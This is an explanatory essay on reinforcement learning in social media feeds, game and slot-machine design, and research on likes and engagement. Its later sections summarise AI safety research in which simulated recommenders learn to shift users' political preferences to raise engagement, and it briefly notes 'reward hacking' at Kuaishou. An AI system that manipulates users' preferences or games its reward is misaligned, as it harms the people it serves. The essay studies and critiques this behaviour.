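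| Probability per draw (π) | Chance of appearing in 16 draws | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
| 10% | 81% | 3.3 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 0.08 |

A video that already has a 30% chance on each draw gains almost nothing from further success, which leaves probability for others.

The engineers tested each part on live users. To measure the value of exploration, they gave 5% of users recommendations drawn at random according to the policy's probabilities, and trained a model partly on the results. That model raised viewing time by 0.07% compared with one trained on the same amount of data without exploration. The correction ratio nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old model's favorites. It produced no significant change in viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. Adding the multiplier for several videos raised viewing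 time by 0.85% and lowered the number viewed by 0.16%.

Rawat cautions against adding these figures together, because each experiment used the previous winner as its baseline. More importantly, every model in these tests used the same reward, summed over the same hours. Correcting for biased data and for multi-video pages helped, but a bandit that learned from old logs would need similar corrections. The paper's experiments did not test whether looking several hours ahead, the feature that separates reinforcement learning from a bandit, made any difference.

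### SlateQ

The study by Ie and colleagues, also at YouTube, comes closer to answering that question. They adapted Q-learning to a slate, meaning a list of items that the user sees together. Q-learning needs a value for every possible action, and if each action is a list, there are far too many. Even 100 videos make about 17 trillion different sets of ten. Their method, SlateQ, builds the value of a list from the values of its items:

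value of a list = sum over items of (probability that the user picks the item × long-term value of the item)

Suppose a list has two videos. The user has a 30% chance of picking the first, which would lead to 10 minutes of viewing now and later, and a 10% chance of picking the second, which would lead to 40 minutes. The list's expected value is 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. A system that ranked by clicks would rank the first video higher, even though the second adds more expected viewing time. The formula assumes that people pick at most one video from a list and that the videos they pass over don't affect them later. But a homepage full of alarming headlines might well affect someone who clicks on none of them.

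The researchers used SARSA, a simpler relative of Q-learning, for the live test on YouTube's homepage. Q-learning values an action as if the best possible choices will follow it, while SARSA values it as if the system will keep choosing as it does now. They ran the new model for three weeks on a small share of users. It had the same network structure and input data as YouTube's existing model, which predicted only immediate engagement. Users with the new model spent significantly more time per session throughout the test. The two models differed mainly in whether they counted future engagement, so this test gives better evidence than the REINFORCE tests did that counting it keeps people watching.

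### "Reinforce" in the press

The REINFORCE system became widely known in June 2019, when Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote about a young man who had been drawn into far-right politics on YouTube. Roose called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine" and quoted from a talk by Minmin Chen, the paper's first author. Chen had described it as YouTube's most successful launch in two years and said it could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was the most successful in that period. He said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing the bias toward popular videos.

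The paper partly supports both sides. The system was designed to increase total engagement over a period, as Roose reported, and it moved nominations away from the most popular videos, as the spokesman said. But the period was 4 to 10 hours, which is too short for a plan to change someone's politics over months, and another model decided which nominations the user saw. Chen and colleagues didn't report what the less popular videos were about, so their results can't show whether the change led people toward extreme content or harmless niche hobbies. Whether such systems learn to change users' preferences is a separate theoretical question.

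Jason Gauci, an engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations before joining Facebook, objected to this kind of criticism on other grounds. In CoRecursive's podcast interview *Reinforcement Learning At Facebook*, he was asked about *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary that accuses platforms of manipulating their users. Gauci hadn't seen it, but he thought the critics' case against the industry assumed bad intent, whereas the people in his meetings wanted to provide value and had trouble measuring it. He also agreed that the software was "doing everything it can to optimize whatever you try to optimize". That concession matters more than his defense of his colleagues' motives, because a system with a badly chosen reward will optimize that reward whatever its designers intended.

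### From capture the flag to Facebook notifications

Gauci's own career comes closest to linking games directly to feeds. As a graduate student, he rebuilt a capture-the-flag computer game that he had once downloaded from America Online, with four players on each side. He trained neural networks to play it by neuroevolution, which makes random changes to many networks, lets them compete, and builds the next generation from the winners. The players learned to surround an opponent together. When two players on a team had been captured, one of the remaining two would lure the other side away while its teammate went for the flag. Gauci hadn't programmed these tactics, and seeing the networks learn them persuaded him to stay for a doctorate.

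Later, at Google, he came to think that YouTube was using supervised learning for a decision problem that called for exploration. Facebook hired him in the mid-2010s to rethink its ranking along these lines. He and a few contractors worked on the main feed but couldn't get reinforcement learning to beat the existing system. The contractors left, and his performance reviews suffered. He asked for permission to publish the code, partly so he could keep working on it if Facebook fired him. Facebook released the software as Horizon in 2018 and later renamed it ReAgent.

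At Facebook, reinforcement learning first succeeded on a much smaller problem, deciding which notifications to send to people who run pages for businesses and groups, for example when someone asks to join. The existing system sent a notification if the owner was likely enough to tap on it. But an owner who taps at three o'clock might have visited the page at four anyway. Gauci's team instead estimated how much value the owner would get from the page with and without the notification, and sent it only if the difference was large enough. By Gauci's account, this cut notifications by 20% to 30% while the measured value rose slightly.

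This is one engineer's recollection, and Facebook chose to measure value by what owners did on the site. Rawat's summary of Facebook's paper on Horizon is somewhat different, saying that the software held the number of notifications close to its previous level and that activity and meaningful interactions increased. The two accounts may describe different tests. In both, reinforcement learning worked for a decision with only two options, send or drop, after it had failed on the feed. By the time of the interview, around five years after Gauci joined Facebook, the feed team was only starting to use the software.

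The policy that sent these notifications was a deep Q-network, the method DeepMind had made famous with Atari games. Gauci's capture-the-flag players had used a different method, so he brought only a way of looking at the problem from the game to Facebook.

### What did not transfer

A program that plays Go can generate as much experience as its owners can pay for, because it can play both sides and the rules determine the result. Gauci told CoRecursive that Facebook had "no self play" and no simulator of its users. Chen and colleagues reported the same problem at YouTube, which could learn the reward for showing a video only by showing it to a real person.

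Failure is also much more harmful at Facebook than in a laboratory. Gauci imagined a training method that produces a good Go player 99% of the time and a terrible one 1% of the time. A laboratory could train two players, with a one in 10,000 chance that both would be terrible. At Facebook, a terrible model might go out to a billion people for a day. ReAgent therefore began by learning to copy the existing system and then moved away from it gradually. Engineers stopped training when they could no longer be, say, 99% sure that the new model was at least as good as the existing one. They released it, collected a day of data and repeated the process. Some models were still improving a year after launch.

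YouTube had to limit exploration for similar reasons. A game-playing program can try random moves, but a random video from YouTube's catalog might be offensive or meant for a different age group. Chen and colleagues chose exploratory videos only from those the model already rated highly.

These obstacles help explain why supervised prediction remained the usual method. Its prediction for each post can be checked within seconds or minutes, whereas a reward that arrives hours later may have little to do with any one recommendation. Companies had also already built their software and testing around supervised prediction. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, names the enormous number of possible actions and the cost of rebuilding working systems as the main reasons reinforcement learning was still rare at this scale.

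Ben Ayed and colleagues turned the supervised model into a simulator. The model predicts how a user would respond to a video, and the program treats the prediction as the user's real response, updates the user's history and recommends another video. This lets it practice without showing bad recommendations to real users. On a live video service, the resulting policy increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, and it made sessions of at least ten interactions 4.71% deeper. Ben Ayed and colleagues consider it an advantage to take the reward from the supervised model, because this keeps the new policy close to behavior they know to be safe. However, the policy also trains on the supervised model's mistakes. AlphaGo's practice games had no such errors, because the rules of Go were the same in training as in the match.

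Other companies have kept supervised ranking and added a reinforcement learning component to it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, describe one at Kuaishou that tries to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators, from a first click to following the creator and sending paid gifts. Its action, a, is an adjustment to the score that the ordinary ranking model has already computed:

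final score = ranking score × (c + w × a)^b

Engineers choose b, c and w, which control how far the adjustment can move a post. Even for this limited role, the data problems are severe. Only about one example in 10,000 includes a gift. Using Kuaishou's logs, the engineers could link an interaction to the previous one between the same two people only 47% of the time, so they trained another model to fill in the missing states.

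### OneRec and the methods of language models

Reinforcement learning has a larger role in Kuaishou's OneRec, which generates recommendations directly from a user's history. OneRec represents each video as a sequence of three codes and learns to produce those codes much as a chatbot produces words. According to the *OneRec Technical Report*, a model that only imitates past data can't do better than the older recommender that chose the videos in that data. Kuaishou therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, as chatbot developers do.

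Its algorithm is a modified form of GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced in 2024 to improve language models at mathematics. For each user in the training sample, OneRec generates 512 videos and a separate reward model scores them. The program then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four videos scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages would be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last video more likely and the first less likely. The user never sees most of these videos, so the reward model acts as a one-step simulator.

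Unlike a mathematics problem, a recommendation has no correct answer, so Kuaishou had to design the reward. The main part of that reward is a preference score from a neural network that learns from clicks, likes, comments, long views and other actions. The score replaces the fixed weighted sum with a combination that can differ from user to user. Engineers still choose how much each kind of action counts, but they now do so by setting weights for the network's training.

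A second part rewards the model for producing codes that belong to real videos. Reinforcement learning without this part reduced the share of valid codes to below 50%, and adding it raised the share to 95%. A third part lowers the reward for clips from content farms, which mostly recycle other people's videos, once those clips exceed a set share of recommendations. It cut their exposure by 9.59% with no loss of watch time. The result is useful to anyone who wants to change what feeds promote, although Kuaishou had a commercial reason to choose that target.

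The engineers also tried a simpler reward, the predicted probability that someone would view the video. In one comparison, a change to the training method raised this reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the difference to slight "reward hacking", in which a program scores well without achieving what its designers wanted.

In week-long tests on 5% of traffic, OneRec increased time in the app by 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, a simpler version of the app. For someone who spends an hour a day there, that is about 19 and 45 seconds. These gains are large by the company's standards, but not all of them came from reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning only matched the old recommender, with changes in app time of 0.01% and 0.06%, and likes fell by 2% or more. The larger gains appeared when Kuaishou also used the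 reward model to pick the best of the generated videos before showing them. In a separate comparison, adding the preference reward to OneRec's training increased app time by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Lite.

### How much feeds owe to games

Some components of social media feeds descend from game-playing AI, but feeds as a whole do not. The clearest link is the deep Q-network, which went from Atari games to Facebook's notifications and several other companies' recommenders within a few years. The link is weaker for REINFORCE. AlphaGo and YouTube both used it, but Williams had published it more than two decades earlier, so YouTube's system shares a source with AlphaGo rather than descending from it. The link is more distant still for Kuaishou's OneRec, which uses GRPO, a variant of an algorithm that OpenAI tested on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. GRPO was used in chatbots before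 it reached Kuaishou.

Engagement-ranking algorithms descend mainly from the news, film and television recommenders of the 1990s and 2000s. Paul Covington helped design YouTube's watch-time model in 2016 and also co-wrote the REINFORCE and SlateQ papers. So at YouTube, people who already built recommenders adopted reinforcement learning as an additional tool. X's 2026 ranker still uses a weighted sum of predictions.

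Most of the harms that critics attribute to feeds also don't require reinforcement learning. A company could remove it from its feed and still promote whatever provokes the most replies. Facebook's 2018 formula, for example, rewarded angry comments without any planning ahead. Companies that have added reinforcement learning mostly report gains of around 1% or less in total viewing or app time. SlateQ does suggest that counting future engagement keeps people on a platform longer, which makes the choice of reward more important.

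## Techniques borrowed from video-game and slot-machine design

Critics who trace social media to games often mean that app designers copied the methods slot machines and video games use to keep people playing. In this account, the user learns from rewards and the designer controls how those rewards are delivered, whereas in the systems described so far, a program does the learning. The record supports some of this account, but several of the best-known features have other origins.

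### Reinforcement schedules

The psychologist B. F. Skinner put rats and pigeons in boxes where pressing a lever or pecking a disk released food. One Saturday in the 1930s, he worked out that his rats would finish their pellets before Monday, so he began rewarding only one press a minute, and the rats kept pressing. He and Charles Ferster later cataloged the effects of many rules for when to give a reward in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957).

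| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th press | Fast pressing, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | A number of presses that varies around 50 | Fast pressing with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first press after one minute | Slow pressing that speeds up toward the end of the minute |
| Variable interval | The first press after a wait that varies around one minute | Steady, moderate pressing |

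An animal on a fixed schedule has little reason to press again soon after eating, whereas on a variable schedule any press might produce food. Unpredictable rewards also make it hard to notice when the food has run out. A rat that has earned a pellet with every press finds out almost at once. But if each press has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a pellet, there is a 13% chance that the next 100 presses will earn nothing even when food is still available, so the rat can learn very little from a long run of unrewarded presses.

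Slot machines pay on a variable ratio schedule. *The Emotional Reinforcement Mechanism of and Phased Intervention Strategies for Social Media* (2025) attributes people's frequent use of social media to the same schedule. This describes scrolling reasonably well, since each swipe has some chance of bringing up a good post, but it describes checking for likes poorly. Likes accumulate whether or not anyone looks, so checking twenty times in an hour brings no more likes than checking once at the end. That is closer to a variable interval schedule, on which Skinner's animals responded more slowly.

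### From casinos and Facebook games to apps

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent 15 years studying video slot machines and the people who build and play them. According to KQED's *What Slot Machines and Apps Have in Common*, she found four features that help produce a trancelike state players call the "machine zone": the player is alone, the game has no natural end, play is fast, and near-wins tempt the player to continue. In the early 2010s she noticed the same features in phone apps. Her fieldwork is strong evidence about how casinos designed their machines, but it shows only that social media resembles them, not that anyone at Facebook or Twitter had studied slot machines.

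Social media feeds resemble slot machines least in their use of near misses. A computer-controlled slot machine can draw one of 64 numbers for each reel and assign one number to the jackpot symbol but, for example, five to each of the blanks on either side of it. The symbol then lands on the payline in 1.6% of spins and just above or below it in 15.6%. Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, told KQED that apps do something similar by working out what users want and giving them something close to it instead. But the published designs of X and YouTube put the posts or videos with the highest predicted scores first. When feeds miss, it is mostly because they predict any one person's preferences poorly, not because they are designed to produce near misses, though the effect may feel the same to the user.

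A better-documented route ran through Stanford, where B. J. Fogg founded a laboratory in 1998 to study what he called persuasive technology. In his model, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide, so a designer can increase a behavior by making it easier or prompting it at a better moment. In 2007 he taught a course in which students built Facebook apps and tracked their growth. The apps attracted 16 million users in ten weeks. Mike Krieger, who later co-founded Instagram, had also studied with Fogg. However, Fogg's model does not cover unpredictable rewards, and he had written about the ethics of persuasion well before these apps appeared.

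Game techniques also reached social media through games played on Facebook. In Zynga's FarmVille, launched in 2009, crops ripened after a set number of hours and withered if the player returned too late. Zynga tracked the share of new players who returned the next day and the ratio of daily to monthly users. A game with 20 million daily and 80 million monthly users has a ratio of 0.25, so the average player turns up about one day in four. Ken Rudin, who ran analytics at Zynga, later took a similar job at Facebook. But Facebook was counting its active users before Zynga existed, so it can't have learned to do that from FarmVille.

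Nir Eyal, who had co-founded a company that placed advertisements in social games, drew on both Fogg's work and Skinner's experiments in *Hooked* (2014), a handbook for product designers. He describes a loop in which a trigger such as a notification prompts an action such as opening the app, and a variable reward follows. The user then invests something, perhaps by posting or following someone, which makes the next trigger more likely to work. The book shows that product designers were being taught Skinner's findings by 2014. However, many of Eyal's examples were existing products such as Facebook, Twitter and Pinterest, so he was largely explaining features that other people had already built.

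### Where individual features came from

**Infinite scroll** loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page. Aza Raskin, an interface designer, created it in 2006 so that people wouldn't have to click through numbered pages. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting addiction* links it to Schüll's machine zone because it removes interruptions, and quotes Raskin's regret that he "didn't think more about how this thing would be used". Its effect resembles a slot machine's, but nothing in Raskin's account suggests he borrowed the idea from one.

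**Pull-to-refresh** is the downward swipe that loads new posts. According to Make Tech Easier, Loren Brichter invented it for Tweetie, a Twitter app, and Twitter later bought his company. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, compared the gesture to a slot machine's lever in testimony to the US Senate. This is only a resemblance, and an odd one, because casinos had largely abandoned the lever. Replacing levers with buttons and reels with screens made the games three to four times faster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* on Schüll's book about machine gambling.

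**Streaks** count how many days in a row someone has used an app. Snapchat introduced them in 2015 for pairs of friends who message each other daily. Games had long offered daily rewards, and EA, the publisher of the shooting game Apex Legends, still describes rewards for progress as a way to keep players "feeling rewarded and engaged". The similarity makes it plausible that Snapchat borrowed the idea from games, but doesn't prove it. Unlike a slot machine's payout, a streak's reward is certain, and people return because they would lose the count if they stopped.

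**Autoplay** starts the next video without a click. YouTube turned it on by default in 2015, after Netflix had begun doing something similar with television episodes. Broadcast television, where one program always follows another, is a closer precedent than any game.

**Notification timing** at Facebook has a documented connection to games through the Atari algorithm described earlier, not through game design. Gauci described this work to CoRecursive as "re-engagement marketing" and compared it to deciding when to email a Toyota owner about buying another car. In 2018, Krieger denied a rumor that Instagram holds back likes and releases them in bursts, a practice that would be much more like a casino's.

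### Matchmaking for engagement

The clearest case of a game and a feed with the same objective comes from Electronic Arts (EA). Online games usually match players of similar skill, on the theory that people enjoy close contests. In 2017, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, in *EOMM*, proposed choosing opponents so that as many people as possible keep playing. They had data on 36.9 million one-on-one matches by 1.68 million players of an EA game, which showed that the risk of quitting for a week depended on recent results:

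| Last three results | Players who stopped for at least a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6% to 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Ana has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If Ana wins, their combined risk is about 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6 points. If Ben wins, it is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. Ignoring draws, an even match has an expected risk of 8.2, and a match that Ana has an 80% chance of winning has a risk of about 7.8. The system would therefore tend to match Ana with someone weaker than Ben, and Ben with someone stronger than Ana. It computes the expected risk for every possible pair of waiting players and finds the set of pairings with the lowest total. The same method could maximize playing time or spending instead, and the EA team suggested also using it to connect friends on social networks.

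The team tested the method only in simulation, counting a player as lost after eight hours away. In pools of 200 to 500 people, the method kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill, but it did slightly worse in pools of 100. The team calculated that the 0.7% advantage would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. But the simulation used the same model to choose the matches and to predict who would quit, so it couldn't test whether real people would behave as the model predicted. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* reports that a later study with a similar aim found a gain of 4% to 6% in an analysis of 5.4 million online chess matches.

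The 2017 paper does not report that EA ever used the system. Many players suspect that companies use such systems, especially after a run of lopsided games. Aaron Li, an Apex Legends designer, denied that his game uses one, according to Twinfinite. Endless Mode's *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash* reports that the makers of Marvel Rivals, a game from another company, issued the same denial in August 2025. Players can't inspect the matchmaking software, so they can't confirm or refute these denials.

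### Do people learn from likes?

If likes work like the food pellets in Skinner's boxes, people should post more often when likes are plentiful. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this on about a million posts by 4,168 people. Roughly half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

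Their model, adapted from research on animals, treats each post as a press of a lever. Posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. A simple way to write the trade-off is

net reward = likes − C ÷ t − R × t

where t is the time since the last post, C is how much effort posting costs the person, and R is the average rate at which they have been earning rewards. The best waiting time is √(C ÷ R), so if rewards become four times as plentiful, the ideal gap between posts halves. The model doesn't assume that people calculate this. It assumes they adjust by trial and error. Someone who posts sooner than usual and gets a better result than expected will tend to post sooner again.

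This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. They waited about 18%, or eight hours, less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. These are correlations, and a person on vacation might both post more often and take pictures that people like more.

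The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, supposedly from other participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is evidence that likes affect posting, but the plausible range for the effect is wide, at roughly 2% to 20%, and a short session of sharing memes with strangers is very different from using Instagram for years.

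Later work has supported the basic finding, but only for some users. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, reanalyzed the Instagram data and found that likes mainly sped up posting by people who posted infrequently. They couldn't tell when the likes had arrived, so they also followed Facebook users in real time. Reactions and comments led occasional posters to post again sooner but made no difference to habitual posters, even though the habitual posters said they cared about others' reactions.

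In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They developed their analysis on 1,138 of these users, registered it publicly, and repeated it on the other 1,558. The best model combined learning from likes with a habit of posting at the usual pace, and outperformed the model by Lindström and colleagues. Frequent posters relied more on habit, while younger people and women responded more to likes. Turner and colleagues assumed that the number of likes doesn't depend on how long someone waits to post, which they concede is unlikely on a real platform. They found no link between any of these patterns and wellbeing.

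Evidence on teenagers is mixed. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the 2021 model to 1.7 million Instagram posts and estimated that adolescents were 44% more sensitive to likes than adults. Because individuals varied so much, this was a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 194 people, a drop in likes lowered adolescents' mood by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and adults' by 2.7. The drop always came in the second half, so boredom may account for some of the change. The team reported no difference in posting speed, but the statistic they gave tests only whether the drop affected the two age groups differently.

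These studies all measure posting, but engagement ranking mainly affects what people see when they scroll. A dissertation, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, applies the idea to both activities and attributes frequent posting and scrolling to habit.

### The dopamine account

In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that the company had set out to give users "a little dopamine hit" whenever someone liked or commented on a post. The phrase became the standard explanation of why people can't put down their phones. Parker's remark is evidence of how some early executives thought, but he stepped down as president in 2005, more than three years before Facebook added the Like button. Some scientific reviews make a similar claim about dopamine. *Social Media Algorithms and Teen Addiction* (2025), for example, states that platforms exploit the brain's reward system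 by increasing dopamine release.

The brain scans usually cited for this measure changes in blood flow, not dopamine. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* (2025) describes two studies in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated feed. Their reward regions became more active both when they received likes and when they gave them to others. Food and money also activate these regions, so the activity shows that people find likes rewarding but can't show that they are addicted.

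In experiments on monkeys in the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons fired when a reward was better than expected and hardly responded to one that the animal fully expected. This response resembles the error signal in temporal-difference learning. It makes dopamine part of how animals learn about almost anything they value, rather than the dose of pleasure described in popular accounts. A burst of dopamine is not in itself a sign of addiction. Lindström and colleagues write that they can't tell from their behavioral data what happens in the brain or whether heavy use is addictive.

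Claims of lasting damage have even less support. *Smartphones and Cognition* found in 2017 that no study had followed people over time to test whether devices were "rewiring our brains". *Not Feeling It* (2026) still describes the link between problematic social media use and a reduced capacity for pleasure as a question that needs testing. Researchers also disagree about the word "addiction". *Digital Being* (2024) cites a review that found symptoms in roughly 10% of users, but also cites researchers who argue that internet addiction does not exist.

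People may still find it hard to stop. The studies of posting suggest that the heaviest users may post out of habit rather than a craving for the next like. If so, hiding like counts would do little for them. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface that cues the habit might work better.

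## What theory and simulation predict about engagement ranking

If people use an app partly out of habit, the time they spend on it is a poor measure of how much they benefit from it. Economists and computer scientists have formalized this concern in a model. Other researchers, several of them in AI safety, have argued that a system rewarded for future engagement could increase its reward by changing what its users want.

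### More use, less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that infers what users want from what they do to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

In the model, every user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's judgment counts as what the person really wants. The user views items one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it has a probability q of still wanting more. Viewing each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever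 else the user could have been doing.

A visit therefore has two phases. At first the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds an average of p ÷ (1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back:

items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

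With v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 19) | 0 (a visit would cost 4) |

In the last row, the user foresees that a visit would do more harm than good and stays away. If a platform kept raising p, engagement would rise by half and then drop to zero, which may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

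The platform can't detect the problem from the length of visits. Suppose it kept p at zero and improved its content so that q rose from 0.9 to about 0.923. Visits would again last 13 items, but their value would rise to 6.5 instead of falling to 2. An A/B test that measured only time would score the two changes equally. Kleinberg and his coauthors assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the failure in their model comes from misreading behavior rather than from greed. A well-meaning outsider whose browser extension re-ranked the feed by the user's activity would make the same mistake.

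Content that is hard to put down may also be better. If the average value of an item rose with p, from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.4p, the value of a visit would peak at 6, when p was 0.5 and visits lasted 11 items. A platform that kept lengthening visits would get them to about 18.6 items, when they would be worth nothing to the user. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to value only until visits reached 11 items.

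The model's conclusions depend heavily on its decision to side with the reflective self, though some people are quite happy to have spent an evening on silly videos. The model also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth on average, so nobody keeps using an app that harms them on balance. People who underestimate their own impulses might keep using such an app. The size of p for real users has to be measured, and the self-control experiments described later provide relevant evidence.

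### The incentive to change the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the solution for an algorithm that maximizes clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising. Russell later listed this kind of manipulation among the risks of existing AI systems in a written statement to the US Senate.

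The argument needs four premises: recommendations change what people want later, some of those changes make people easier to please, the system's reward includes the later engagement, and the system can learn from its data how its recommendations affect that engagement.

Russell's passage describes an algorithm that maximizes the probability of a click on the items it presents. Ordinary ranking models do this, but they don't meet the premise about later engagement. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and a single right-wing article would annoy this user enough to raise the click rate on every later left-wing article to 42%. The table shows the expected clicks if the system starts with a left-wing or a right-wing article and then shows only left-wing ones.

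| Recommendations that count toward the reward | Left-wing article first | Right-wing article first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| 30 | 12.00 | 12.28 |

Showing the right-wing article loses 0.30 clicks immediately (0.10 instead of 0.40) and adds 0.02 clicks to each later recommendation, so it increases total clicks only if the system counts more than 15 later recommendations. A one-step predictor therefore never shows the article, and neither does a system that counts ten recommendations.

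Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that making a program shortsighted doesn't always remove the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as when it drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A program rewarded only for the current round should defect, and programs trained with ordinary REINFORCE almost always did.

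The three researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Those that cooperated tended to score higher, so the training copied them, although no program received a reward for looking ahead. On a simulated news site, the same training method improved predictions faster and changed users' interests faster. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changing interests into the simulation, so the experiment tested only whether the training method would exploit them.

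A/B testing gives platforms an outer loop too. A company that keeps whichever version wins a week-long test selects for engagement over a week, even if its model predicts only the next click. But this search is much weaker than the one in the simulation, because engineers compare only a few versions at a time and the differences are usually tiny.

### Tampering and how to measure it

A recommender can change people's preferences without having learned to do so to increase its reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a test for distinguishing learned manipulation from incidental influence. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

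The simulated recommender picks 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user has the click rates used in the example above, and the "strong right" user has the same rates with left and right swapped. Each article from the opposing side raises a partisan user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

In a simulation, a Q-learning program used roughly the first quarter of each session to identify the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, and in the second half it showed them mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists centrist articles, because nothing in the simulation could polarize them.

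The manipulation gained very little. A crude program that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy anyway. But the result also means that, in this simulation at least, a company could have avoided the policy with almost no loss of reward.

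These results all depend on the rule that opposing articles polarize people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, but the rule greatly simplifies that finding. If opposing articles made people more moderate, showing them would not serve the program's objective.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to catch such a policy before a company releases it. They train a model on logs of past recommendations and choices, then use it to predict how people's preferences would move under a new recommender. They value the items people would end up choosing by three standards: the preferences people have by then, the ones they started with, and the "natural" ones they would have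 developed if the recommendations had been random. In their simulation, the totals were:

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learning recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender by pushing most users toward the same preferences. Their choices had slightly negative value when measured against their original preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a system can shift preferences substantially without any incentive to do so.

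The penalty, which gives all three standards equal weight in training, largely fixed the problem. It also cut engagement by 30%, to below the level of the one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but it would be large for a company that counts a 0.1% gain as a success.

The researchers acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. Simulated users behave less randomly when their preferences lie in a particular region, which makes them more rewarding to serve. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's premise about predictability instead of testing it. The "natural" standard is also debatable, since a random feed is an odd stand-in for life without a recommender.

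### How far ahead real systems look

The argument matters for real feeds only if their rewards extend far enough into the future. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted engagement over 4 to 10 hours. Kuaishou's OneRec also uses reinforcement learning, but Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues argue in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that systems like it learn to agree with a reward model and don't optimize long-term reward.

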